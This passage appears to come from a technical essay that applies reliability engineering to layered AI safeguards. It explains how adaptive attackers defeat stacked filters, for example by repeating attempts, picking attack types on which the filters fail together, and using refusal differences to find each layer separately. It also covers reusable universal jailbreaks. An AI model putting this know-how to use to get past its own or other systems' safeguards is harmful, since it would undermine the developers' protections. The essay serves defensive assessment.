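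Salako and Zhao also find that more clean tests can eventually reduce confidence. They imagine an assessor who gives a 5% probability to clustering and wants to claim a pfd below one in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. If the tests are independent, a system with even a very small pfd should fail at some point, so an extremely long clean run makes it more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the testers could not recognise a failure.

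The fall to zero depends on the pessimistic assumption that clustering occurs only in systems that miss the target. An assessor who thought clustering equally likely in good systems would keep some confidence. The warning about easy tests is still sound. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe cases in which seeing a few isolated failures leaves an assessor more confident than seeing none would, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

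Demands in use can also depend on one another. Engineers have long known that a system's inputs may drift into a failure region and stay there for a while, or that its surroundings may become steadily more stressful, and an adaptive attacker deliberately causes both.

Suppose a filter misses one in 1,000 phrasings of a harmful request, and an attacker tries phrasings at random until one works and then repeats it. The first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, so the filter will fail on about 9,000 of 10,000 attempts, or 90%, even though its chance of failing on the first attempt is 0.1%. The developer can reduce this failure rate by noticing the attack and banning the account or repairing the filter. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer attempts to find a phrasing that works.

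Salako and Zhao's model cannot describe this attacker because it assumes a constant pfd. They point out that when the pfd changes over time, a better measure is the probability that the system gets through a given period without failing.

### Components that may have no failure region

A component with an empty failure region has a pfd of zero for every mix of demands, regardless of their order or who picks them. Testing alone cannot establish that the region is empty, but engineers sometimes assign a probability to its being empty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a component "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough, and checked thoroughly enough, that it might credibly never fail dangerously. The idea came from Sizewell B, where the primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code but the secondary one was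 simple enough for a claim of possible perfection.

Littlewood and Rushby consider a one-out-of-two system in which channel A fails on a random demand with probability p_A, and channel B has a probability p_B of being imperfect. They assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B has a flaw doesn't vary from demand to demand, so knowing it wouldn't change the probability that A fails on the next random demand. For known values of p_A and p_B, the system's probability of failure on demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B. If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, this bound is one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement, for a total of about two in 100,000.

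Their calculation assumes random demands but can be adapted to an attacker. An attacker who has found a way past channel A can make it fail every time, so p_A becomes 1. That leaves p_B, or about one in 100. This is 500 times weaker than the original claim, but it gets no worse whatever the attacker sends, as long as the allowance for shared mistakes still holds. The one in 100 is the chance that channel B has a flaw at all, rather than the rate at which it fails. Attackers may be able to use such a flaw again and again, but there is a 99% chance that channel B has none and withstands every attack.

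*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) compares two claims about a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that the system never fails, an assessor could show either that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most one in 100,000 or that it has a 90% chance of containing no faults. The pfd claim depends on the mix of demands, but the claim about faults remains valid in any new use with the same range of possible demands and the same correct responses. To support a claim that a component under attack has no faults, the analysis therefore has to cover every input that can reach it, however unlikely in normal use.

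Being almost perfect is much less useful against an attacker than under random demands. Strigini and Povyakalo also discuss software whose pfd is either zero or extremely close to it. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, applies the idea to a one-out-of-two system with a "quasi-perfect" channel. A failure region that contains one input in a billion hardly matters if demands are random, but an attacker may find an input in that region and use it every time.

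### Which AI safeguards could be possibly perfect

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe two situations where a claim of perfection is plausible. In one, the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and engineers have checked it with great care. In the other, the claim covers only one kind of failure, and a formal proof shows that this kind cannot occur. Littlewood and Rushby add that a single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim.

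Refusal training and learned filters do not come close to meeting these conditions. They are complex, many have known jailbreaks, and nobody has defined "harmful request" precisely enough to use in a proof.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) nevertheless attempted a proof for three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text. Such a classifier converts a text into a long list of numbers and uses them to label the text toxic or harmless. The researchers drew boxes around the numbers for 10,000 known toxic texts and checked whether the final step would flag every point inside. For all three classifiers, and for every way of drawing the boxes, the final step would have labelled some of these points harmless.

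This is weaker evidence than a jailbreak because Kezins and colleagues could not turn the points back into text, so some of them may not correspond to any possible request. A successful proof would also have been limited, covering only the last step of the classifier and only harm that resembled the known examples. They also calculated a second type of certificate, the probability that the classifier flags a harmful point drawn from a distribution fitted to those examples. This probability again depends on a mix of demands.

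*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some language models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. Any such filter cannot distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones. This rules out a general proof that a fast filter will work for whatever model is behind it. The models in the proof are artificial, so the theorem does not show that any particular filter in use has a failure region. The theorem applies only to filters that let innocent prompts through, because a filter that blocked every request would have no failure region but would make the model unusable.

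Simple controls that do not judge content are better candidates. Access controls, which Anthropic lists among its safeguards for Claude Fable 5, may only need to look up an account and check whether it has permission. A developer could plausibly claim that, with high probability, no request from an account without permission will ever reach a particular model. Removing a tool is similar, since a model with no connection to laboratory equipment cannot operate it, however the request is worded.

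Even proofs about simple software have gaps. The blog post *who watches the watchers* reports a test of a formally verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The test revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the system used for the verification, and the verified program relied on that runtime. An access check likewise depends on the login system and on the staff who grant permission. The claim would also not cover people who misuse their permission or someone using a stolen account. In both cases the check would have worked correctly and the harmful request would still reach the model.

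## How layers fail together when attacks are chosen

An access check may have no failure region, but refusal training and learned filters do. A developer who stacks such layers relies on their failure regions overlapping little, so that one layer catches what another misses. Reliability theory has an exact expression for this overlap, which shows how much it depends on the mix of attacks.

### The joint-failure equation

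Having argued that probability applies to deliberate attacks, Littlewood and Strigini consider two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. Their reasoning applies equally to two AI filters, A and B, either of which can block a request. Let P(x) be the share of attack x in the operational profile. The difficulty functions θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the probabilities that A and B miss it. Averaging them over the profile gives each filter's probability of failure on demand (pfd):

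Q_A = Σ P(x)θ_A(x) and Q_B = Σ P(x)θ_B(x)

Littlewood and Strigini assume that for any one attack, whether A misses it has no influence on whether B does. Both then miss attack x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and a random attack gets past both with probability

P(both miss) = Σ P(x)θ_A(x)θ_B(x)

This usually differs from Q_A × Q_B. The difference is the covariance of the two difficulty functions, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

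cov(θ_A, θ_B) = Σ P(x)(θ_A(x) − Q_A)(θ_B(x) − Q_B)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four sums. One of them is the probability that both miss, and the other three add up to −Q_A Q_B. Therefore

P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If B tends to miss the same attacks as A, the covariance is positive, and the probability that both miss an attack is higher than the product of their separate miss probabilities. If the covariance is zero, the joint probability equals that product. If it is negative, B is strongest where A is weak, and the joint probability is lower than the product. In the best case, B catches everything A misses and the joint probability is zero.

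Two filters' misses can have positive covariance even if nothing connects the filters. A miss by A is evidence that the attack was hard to catch, which makes a miss by B more likely. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some experiments with separately written programs, the covariance "dwarfed the product" of the programs' individual failure probabilities.

The assumption behind the equation holds automatically for filters that always give the same verdict on the same request. It may not hold when one layer is refusal training and the other is an output filter. The filter judges the answer the model gives, so chance variation in that answer affects both layers.

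### From a weighted average to a maximum

Suppose that harmful requests come in three types, with these invented figures:

| Attack type | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Share × both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| All | 1 | 0.0104 | 0.0087 | | 0.0031 |

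Tested alone, each filter misses about 1% of attacks. Multiplying the two miss rates, 0.0104 and 0.0087, predicts that both filters will miss about 9 × 10^-5 of attacks, or one in 11,000. The true rate is about 3.1 × 10^-3, or one in 320, which is 34 times higher. Nearly all of the difference is covariance, which comes from the third type of attack. That type makes up 1% of attacks but 97% of joint failures.

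If an attacker always uses the third type, the chance of getting past both filters is 0.3, over 3,000 times the figure from multiplication, although neither filter has changed. The rate of 3.1 × 10^-3 is an average of the "both miss" column, weighted by the shares. An attacker who controls the shares can put all the weight on the largest entry, which makes the joint rate equal to that entry. Even if only one harmful request in ten came from such an attacker, the joint rate would rise to 3.3%. An attacker who does not know which type works best can try all three, which takes little effort with such a short list.

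When every attack is of the third type, the covariance is zero because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The filters then fail independently, and an attack is most likely to get past both.

The table takes for granted that multiplication is correct within each type. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is so if at least one of the filters has practically the same miss probability for every attack of that type. Otherwise a developer can fall back on a simpler fact: both filters cannot miss an attack more often than the better one does. If Q_A|i and Q_B|i are the miss rates for type i, then

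P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(type i) × min(Q_A|i, Q_B|i)

In the example this gives 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.005 = 0.0077, only slightly better than the 0.0087 for filter B alone. If the attacker always picks the third type, the bound rises to 0.5, and it holds only if the attacker's requests within that type resemble the ones in the tests.

Filters whose failures have zero covariance in ordinary traffic can still fail together under attack. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are in a rare language and 10% use some disguise, independently, so 1% have both features. Filter A misses half of the requests in the rare language and nothing else. Filter B misses half of the disguised requests and nothing else. Each has a pfd of 0.05, and the pair misses 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 of all harmful requests, which equals 0.05 × 0.05. No amount of testing on ordinary traffic would reveal any dependence. Yet an attacker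 who sends disguised requests in the rare language gets through 25% of the time, 100 times as often as harmful requests in ordinary traffic.

Negative covariance would not help here either. If only one ordinary request in 1,000 combined the two features, the joint failure rate would be 0.00025, a tenth of the product of the two layers' failure rates. An attacker who sent such a request would still have a 25% chance of getting past both layers. When an attacker can send any request, that chance can be as high as the largest value of θ_A(x)θ_B(x).

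Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, looked for the mix of demands on which a second program helps least. They define difficulty slightly differently, as the probability that a program chosen at random from all those developers might write to a specification fails on a given demand. Two programs from the same process share one difficulty function. For any mix of demands, the expected probability of failure on demand for a pair is at most θ(hi) times that of a single program, where θ(hi) is the difficulty of the hardest demand. If some demand defeats every program, θ(hi) is 1 and the bound does not guarantee any benefit from the second program.

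Bishop and Strigini illustrate this with about 3,000 programs that people had written for a simple mathematical problem. On the easiest inputs 10% of the programs failed, and on the hardest 23% did. They show that dependence can raise a pair's probability of failure above the product of the two programs' individual probabilities by a factor of at most (k + 1)²/4k, where k is the ratio of the highest difficulty to the lowest. Here k is 2.25, so the increase is at most 17%. Moving all demands from the easiest input to the hardest, however, makes the pair five times as likely to fail, even though multiplication is exactly right in both cases. The choice of demands therefore mattered much more than the dependence between the programs, although the problem was far simpler than a real protection system and the results are averages over possible pairs.

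### Separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to making layers fail on different attacks, and each has a different best possible result.

Separation means isolating the layers from common causes of failure, for example by having different teams build them. At most, it makes the layers independent, and it usually achieves less because they still receive the same inputs. The internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses, stand far apart, so a flood or fire is unlikely to affect more than one of them. But if an attacker finds a back door in software that all of them run, the distance gives almost no protection.

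Forced diversity means building the layers in deliberately different ways, so that they are likely to fail on different attacks. This makes negative covariance possible, at least in theory. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much this can matter for filters that screen the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that they should have blocked. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that both would miss the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%. Yang then paired one of these judges with fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

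Yang warns that this is not a worst-case result, because nobody was attacking the filters during the test. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases from a domain they were not written for. So although the rules and the judge fail almost independently on the pooled cases, the rules may contribute very little against someone who has studied them.

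With tailored diversity, designers go further and use what they know about each layer's weaknesses to make every layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. A developer might train an output filter on jailbreaks that the input filter misses. If the second layer caught every possible attack that the first one missed, the two would never fail together, whatever the mix of attacks. Littlewood and Strigini think this may be unattainable, because every layer lets some attacks through.

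The approach also explains why the two best layers may not make the best pair. A filter with a higher miss rate than the second-best could still work better alongside the best one if the two miss different attacks. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want test results for each category of attack, and complain that most evaluations of intrusion detectors report only averages.

As with the guards at the two ports, which weakness to repair depends on whether attacks arrive by chance or are chosen by an adversary. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds that a defender with a limited budget should concentrate it on priority sites against chance events, but on the most vulnerable site against an adversary.

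The developer faces a similar choice in the three-type example. Suppose it can retrain filter A either to catch every attack of the second type or to cut its miss rate on the third type from 50% to 10%. Retraining on the second type lowers A's pfd to 0.0059, and retraining on the third lowers it to 0.0064, so a developer who looks only at A's average would retrain on the second type. That would leave the attacker's chance of success at 0.3, while retraining on the third type would reduce it to 0.06.

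### Claims of "not worse than independence"

Some engineers multiply the pfds of two channels even though they know the channels may not be independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a protection system that needed a pfd of one in a million. The pfds claimed for its two channels were one in 10,000 and one in 100. The engineers multiplied these figures because they believed them pessimistic enough to make up for some dependence.

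Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this trades pessimism about one thing against optimism about another without saying how much there is of either. They propose a more explicit argument. Two channels are "not worse than independent" if the pair's pfd is no greater than Q_A Q_B, or in other words if the covariance is not positive. The assessor states a doubt d, which is the probability that this is false. Even then the pair is no worse than its better channel, say A. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is therefore at most

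(1 − d)Q_A Q_B + dQ_A

If both channels have a probability of failure on demand of one in 1,000 and the doubt is 10%, the bound is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Testing the complete system can reduce the bound, which falls to about two in 100,000 after 2,000 demands without a failure.

The required number of tests depends heavily on the doubt. To support a claim of one in a million for a system whose channels have pfds of one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, an assessor with 10% doubt needs 43,667 demands without a failure, while one with 1% doubt needs 1,055. There is little evidence for choosing between such values. Littlewood and Povyakalo could find only one relevant experiment, in which the data gave no reason to reject "not worse than independence" for 139 of 162 pairs of programs. That suggests a doubt of about 14%, but the programs were not safety-critical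 and their programmers had not worked under the conditions usual for such software.

All of this refers to a single operational profile, and the claim may become false when the profile changes. In the example with the rare language and the disguise, the filters are exactly independent in ordinary traffic, and an assessor would be right to have no doubt about that. Suppose half of an attacker's requests are blunt ones, which both filters always catch, and the other half combine the rare language with the disguise. Each filter now misses 25% of requests. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 6.25%, but the actual rate is 12.5%.

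This can happen to almost any pair of filters. If a mix contains only attacks x and y, with shares w and 1 − w, the covariance is

w(1 − w)(θ_A(x) − θ_A(y))(θ_B(x) − θ_B(y))

If one attack is harder than another for both filters to catch, then on any mix of the two attacks, the filters fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The filters can therefore do no worse than independent on every mix only if no attack is harder than another for both. AI filters are very unlikely to meet this condition, because nearly all of them catch a blunt request, and a single jailbreak that sometimes gets past both is enough to violate it.

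For other mixes, the claim remains true but is no longer useful. If the attacker sends only requests that combine the two features, each filter misses half of them and the pair misses a quarter, as multiplication predicts. But the assessor calculated with a pfd of 0.05 for each filter, and each pfd is now 0.5. To use the argument against attackers, an assessor would still have to find pfds that hold for the worst mix, which was the original problem.

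### Simulated attacks on two channels

Mathematical bounds give the worst case, while simulations can compare attackers who know different amounts about a system. In *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, Popov (2017) modelled a one-out-of-two system of the kind that industrial plants use for protection. The attacks in this model damage the software itself. Popov's description of the simulation program, *A SAN Model of effect of cyber-attacks on reliability*, explains that each successful malicious demand adds failure regions to a channel, which increases its probability of failure on demand (pfd). The operators respond by patching the software or restoring a clean copy ("cleansing").

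Attacks on the two channels can range from independent to synchronised. Popov found that the system's reliability could be more than ten times worse under synchronised attacks than under independent ones. An assessor could therefore make very different reliability claims about the same two channels with the same maintenance, depending on what they assumed about the attacker. Popov calls the findings "not surprising", but stresses that assessors need an adequate model of the adversary.

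Netkachov, Popov and Salako (2019), in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Efficacy of Defence-in-Depth in Critical Infrastructures*, applied this approach to NORDIC-32, a standard model of a power network with 32 substations. Protection devices in the substations disconnect lines, generators and consumers during an overload. The researchers compared single-channel devices with devices that have two different channels, for example from different vendors.

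About once a week, a simulated attacker tries to break through the firewall of a randomly chosen substation and compromise the devices behind it. A compromised channel keeps working for a time, but it fails about once a day instead of once in ten years, and each failure takes 7.5 hours to repair. An attacker who knows the design compromises both channels in the same attack, while one who doesn't know about the second channel compromises one at a time. Netkachov and colleagues simulated ten years of operation 300 times for each case and recorded the power supplied as a share of the maximum. Without attacks, the network supplied 98.45%.

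| Cleansing | One channel | Two channels, independent attacks | Two channels, synchronised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 79.1% | 94.4% | 89.3% |
| Yearly | 92.3% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Monthly | 97.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

In this model, with yearly cleansing, attacks reduced supply by about 6.2 percentage points in the network with single-channel devices. Adding a second channel reduced the loss to 0.4 points if the attacks were independent, but only to 2.9 if they were synchronised. Without attacks, the second channel made no measurable difference because the devices hardly ever failed.

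The second channel still prevents about half of the loss from synchronised attacks, because a device stops working only while both channels are down, and two compromised channels are often down at different times. An AI stack would get no such benefit against a jailbreak that reliably passes both of its filters. The comparison with AI is also loose because a jailbreak usually exploits an existing weakness in the filters without changing them.

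Netkachov and colleagues assume that a synchronised attack compromises both channels. They do not examine how hard that would be, or whether an attacker could make it easier by working on one channel at a time. But their attacker is weak in one respect, because it picks substations at random even though a single generator provides more than 40% of the network's power. An attacker who targeted that generator would presumably do more damage than the table shows.

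### Why nobody has the difficulty functions

A developer would need real difficulty functions to predict with these models how a real stack will fail. Littlewood and Strigini call these functions "in practice unknowable", because they describe in minute detail how well a detector works against every possible attack. Bishop and Strigini also say they will normally be impossible to estimate for real projects. As a rough substitute, they suggest using the amount of program logic that a demand exercises, since more logic leaves more room for mistakes. In data on 96 industrial control programs, the number of faults grew roughly in proportion to program size. But Bishop and Strigini describe the method as "work in progress", and it has no obvious equivalent for a learned filter, which usually runs the same computation on every request.

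Filters are easy to test, so AI developers can at least measure θ(x) for any request they already have by submitting it repeatedly and counting how often it gets through. They cannot measure θ(x) for requests that nobody has written yet, and one of those may have the largest value of θ_A(x)θ_B(x).

Data on joint failures are only a partial substitute. Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the dependence between the language-model judges came from some actions being harder than others. The estimate varied with how the study measured difficulty and what it counted as a miss.

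Another problem is that the most obvious experiment does not measure how both layers respond to the same prompt, which the joint-failure equation requires. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) considers a researcher who attacks each safeguard separately and notes which harmful goals the attacks achieve. Success on the same goals does not show that two safeguards fail together, because the attacker may have used a different prompt for each, and each safeguard might have stopped the prompt that defeated the other.

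Even with the right data, the equation describes layers that examine the same input in parallel. In a real stack, layers often work in sequence, and one may alter the prompt before the next receives it. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat an attacker's success against the whole stack as a separate quantity that needs its own measurement. They tested a stack of seven safeguards and compared the attacker's success rate with an estimate based on tests of the individual layers. The estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

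## Attacker effort as an alternative measure

The success rate of an attack on a whole stack depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. A 5% success rate after ten attempts indicates a much weaker safeguard than 5% after ten thousand. An alternative is to measure how much work a successful attack takes, as cryptographers do when they count the keys someone would have to try to break a code. This avoids the main difficulty with the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which requires a fixed mix of demands. Evaluators can measure the effort needed to find a successful attack whatever inputs the attackers choose to send.

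### Effort to breach

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed a theory of security modelled on reliability theory. Official ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", mostly reflected the safeguards that developers had built into a system, so a buyer could not tell from a rating how well the system would resist attack. Reliability engineers already measured how systems performed in use, by the time until a failure. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with the attacker's effort, because a system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

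Effort in this sense includes money, time and skill, as well as work that doesn't involve the target, such as practising on another system. Some effort takes almost no time. For example, whether a bribe succeeds depends on its size.

If E is the effort that the next breach will take, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

or the probability that the system withstands attacks costing e. When every hour of work has the same chance of success, R(e) falls exponentially. Attackers who try their most promising ideas first have a declining chance per hour, while attackers who learn from failure have a rising one. Littlewood and colleagues thought that the two tendencies might roughly cancel out, but left the question to experiments, and were already running a pilot. R(e) may also level off above zero, in which case there is some chance that no amount of effort will succeed. A simple access check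 that is possibly perfect would have a curve like this.

In the exponential case, R(e) = exp(−λe) and the average effort to breach is 1/λ. The same calculation used for failure-free tests then applies, with hours in place of demands. Anthropic's bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 went 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, which supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the average effort is at least 1,000/3, or about 330 hours. This claim applies only to attackers like those in the bounty.

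A system's owner usually also wants to know how long the system will go without a breach, which requires an estimate of how much effort attackers will spend per month. If a breach takes 1,000 hours of attacker effort on average and all attackers together spend 100 hours a month, the chance of a year without a breach is exp(−1.2), or about 30%. With ten times as many attackers, the chance is practically zero.

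That calculation adds up the hours of different people, so a thousand people who each spend an hour count the same as one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the two are equivalent. If the thousand people all try the same few ideas, most of them add nothing, whereas a single attacker who learns may become more dangerous with every hour.

### Repeated attempts at one layer

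The easiest effort to count is the number of attempts. If a layer misses each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, it stops all of n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

P(success within n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a layer misses one attempt in 1,000, an attacker has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average number of attempts until the first success is 1 divided by the chance per attempt, or 1,000 here. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applies the first calculation to language models and notes that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, although no single attempt has become more effective.

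The formula behind the confidence bound also gives the attacker's chance of success. This layer has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts on it has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A rate of one failure in 1,000 demands was good enough for the software at Sizewell B, where demands are rare, but it offers little protection against someone who can send 3,000 requests in a day.

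Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show that when difficulty varies, the formula still holds for each request, but the average success rate across all requests rises more slowly because a few very hard ones take many more attempts.

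If the values of p for a set of harmful requests are spread evenly between 0 and 0.002, the average is still 0.001, but after 1,000 attempts at each, the attacker will have succeeded with 57% of them instead of the 63% expected if all were equally hard. After 10,000 attempts, the figures are 95% and 99.995%. The share still unanswered after n attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of exponentially. An average therefore understates the effort needed for the hardest requests and overstates it for the easiest. An attacker needs only the easiest if any of several answers will do.

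### Different keys for three channels

Gashi and colleagues calculated how much effort redundancy adds for an attacker in their motor controller. Three sensors report the motor's position over three cables, and the controller follows the majority and sends its commands back in the same way. The messages are encrypted, so an attacker who taps the cables has to find the keys of two channels to forge a majority. The keys never change during the life of the equipment, so an attacker could record a few messages and work on them elsewhere for years.

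Trying every key of a good modern cipher is not feasible, so Gashi and colleagues assume that some weakness has narrowed the search to T possible keys, which the attacker tries one by one. If all three channels share a key, t attempts will find it with probability τ = t/T.

If each channel has its own key, the best strategy is to work on one channel until its key turns up and only then move to another. Every wrong key that the attacker rules out makes the next attempt on the same channel more likely to succeed. The first key turns up at attempt r with probability 1/T. That leaves t − r attempts for the second key, which succeed with probability (t − r)/T. Adding up the possibilities for r gives, as long as t is no larger than T,

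P(both keys) = t(t − 1)/(2T²) ≈ τ²/2

Someone who divided the effort equally among the three channels would have a chance of only about τ²/3.

| Chance of success the attacker wants | Effort with one shared key | Effort with different keys | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 T | 0.20 T | 10 times |
| 20% | 0.20 T | 0.63 T | 3.2 times |
| 50% | 0.50 T | 1.00 T | 2 times |
| 100% | 1.00 T | 2.00 T | 2 times |

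Different keys therefore help most against attackers who would accept a small chance of success, as they might with a very valuable target. They add little if the attacker has the resources to search most of the keys. To keep the risk of forgery below one in a million, the designer only has to keep the risk for each key to about 1.4 in 1,000.

The model differs from models of accidental faults because the attacker has a single pool of effort to divide among the three channels. Normal operation exposes all three to accidental failure at once, but each attempt the attacker makes on one channel leaves fewer for the others.

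None of this helps if the encryption has a hidden flaw that gives away any key for almost no work, because finding two keys is then as easy as finding one. Gashi and colleagues consider buying the encryption for each channel from a different supplier. If one of the five available products has such a flaw, using one product chosen at random for all three channels gives a 20% chance that the system is open to forgery. Using three different products lowers that chance to zero, since at most one channel can have the flaw, but raises the chance that an attacker can read at least one channel from 20% to 60%. If three of seven products have fatal flaws, using three different products lowers the risk of forgery only from 43% to 37%.

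AI safeguards can share a weakness too. Probes, which are filters that read the main model's internal activity, use little computing power. But The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports a warning from Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, that defences tend to fail together when they all rely on the same internal activity.

### Two layers, searched together or separately

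Suppose two AI layers each miss one attempt in 1,000, independently of each other. If the attacker can see only whether an attempt got past both layers, each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, and the first success takes a million attempts on average. If the attacker can find a way past each layer separately and then combine the two, the average is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 attempts.

| Attempts | One layer | Two layers, searched separately | Two layers, only the combined result visible |
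|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

If the attacker can search for a way past each layer separately, the second layer only doubles the average effort, and a third would add another 1,000 attempts. If the attacker can see only the combined result, each extra layer multiplies the effort by 1,000.

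An attacker can search for a way past each layer separately only if they can tell when they have got past a layer and if the solutions still work when combined. An attacker who can tell the layers apart but has to start again for each combination still needs a million attempts. Both conditions hold in the motor controller. The attacker can recognize a correct key because the decrypted message contains a valid checksum, and that key still works after they find another. The second condition is less certain for AI layers, because wording that gets a request past a filter may also change how the model answers it.

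The figure of a million also depends on the layers being independent for the attacks that people try. In the earlier example with three types of attack, 30% of attacks of the third type got past both filters. An attacker using that type would need three or four attempts on average, even without knowing which filter had blocked the failed ones.

### A PIN in two halves

Wi-Fi Protected Setup, introduced in 2007 to make home networks easier to join, is a well-known example of a system with a secret that attackers could guess in parts. A device could join by sending the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum of the others, so there are ten million valid PINs. But according to CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), the router's replies revealed whether the first four digits were correct. An attacker therefore needed at most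 10,000 attempts for the first half and 1,000 for the second, or 11,000 in total.

*Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* (Viehböck, 2011), which reported the flaw, assumed 1.3 seconds per attempt. At that rate, the longest possible search takes just under four hours, and an average one takes half as long. Some routers had no limit on attempts, so Viehböck calculated how much various lock-outs would slow the search. The last column of the table scales these times up to ten million PINs, as if the router had checked all the digits together.

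| Lock-out | Longest search, halves checked separately | Longest search, whole PIN checked at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 150 days |
| 1 minute after 3 attempts | 2.7 days | 7 years |
| 60 minutes after 15 attempts | 31 days | 76 years |
| 60 minutes after 5 attempts | 92 days | 229 years |

Viehböck points out that routers typically run for months, so even the strictest of these lock-outs might not stop a determined attacker. A much milder lock-out would have been enough if the router's replies had not revealed when the first half of the PIN was correct.

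AI developers should avoid revealing which layer refused a request. A refusal in the model's own words, an immediate error message and an answer that breaks off halfway are easy to tell apart, and each suggests a different layer. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving every refusal the same format and response time. In the paper's tests, an attack succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when the attacker could see which layer had blocked each failed attempt, and on 33% when the attacker developed it on one system and transferred it to another that hid this information. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to hiding the layer alone.

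The 33% result shows that secrecy alone is not enough, because attackers can practise on other systems. McKenzie and colleagues therefore also advise developers to keep their filter models separate from publicly available ones.

### Cheap use after a costly search

An attack can take far more effort to find than to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which FAR.AI estimates the dollar cost of breaking released models, calls a universal jailbreak a "reusable key". Suppose one costs $10,000 to find and 10 cents per use. The first harmful answer costs $10,000.10, but the average over 1,000 answers is $10.10. If the attacker publishes the jailbreak, everyone else pays only 10 cents per answer.

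Effort to breach, like the time to intrusion that Littlewood and Strigini use, covers only the first breach that exploits a particular weakness. Littlewood and colleagues expect that many more may follow with little effort. A developer therefore needs to estimate both how long a jailbreak will take to find and how much harm it will do before it stops working. A safeguard that is hard to break but slow to repair may let through more harmful answers than one that attackers break often but the developer repairs within hours.

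Even an unfinished search can be worth something to other people. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has tried many of a system's possible passwords without success. A second attacker could buy the list of wrong passwords and start where the first one stopped.

In ordinary software, attackers can use a flaw for years after finding it. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) describes a RAND Corporation study of more than 200 security flaws. Once someone had found a flaw, they took a median of 22 days to develop a working attack, while the flaws stayed undetected for an average of 6.9 years. That is over 100 times as long, although the 22 days exclude the search for the flaw. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the filters for all users at once, so a jailbreak need not last for years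 after the developer notices it, but it can keep working until then.

### Bans, deposits and repairs

Account bans limit the number of attempts. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt leads to a ban. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends in a ban with probability (1 − p)d, or leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance that an account succeeds before its ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

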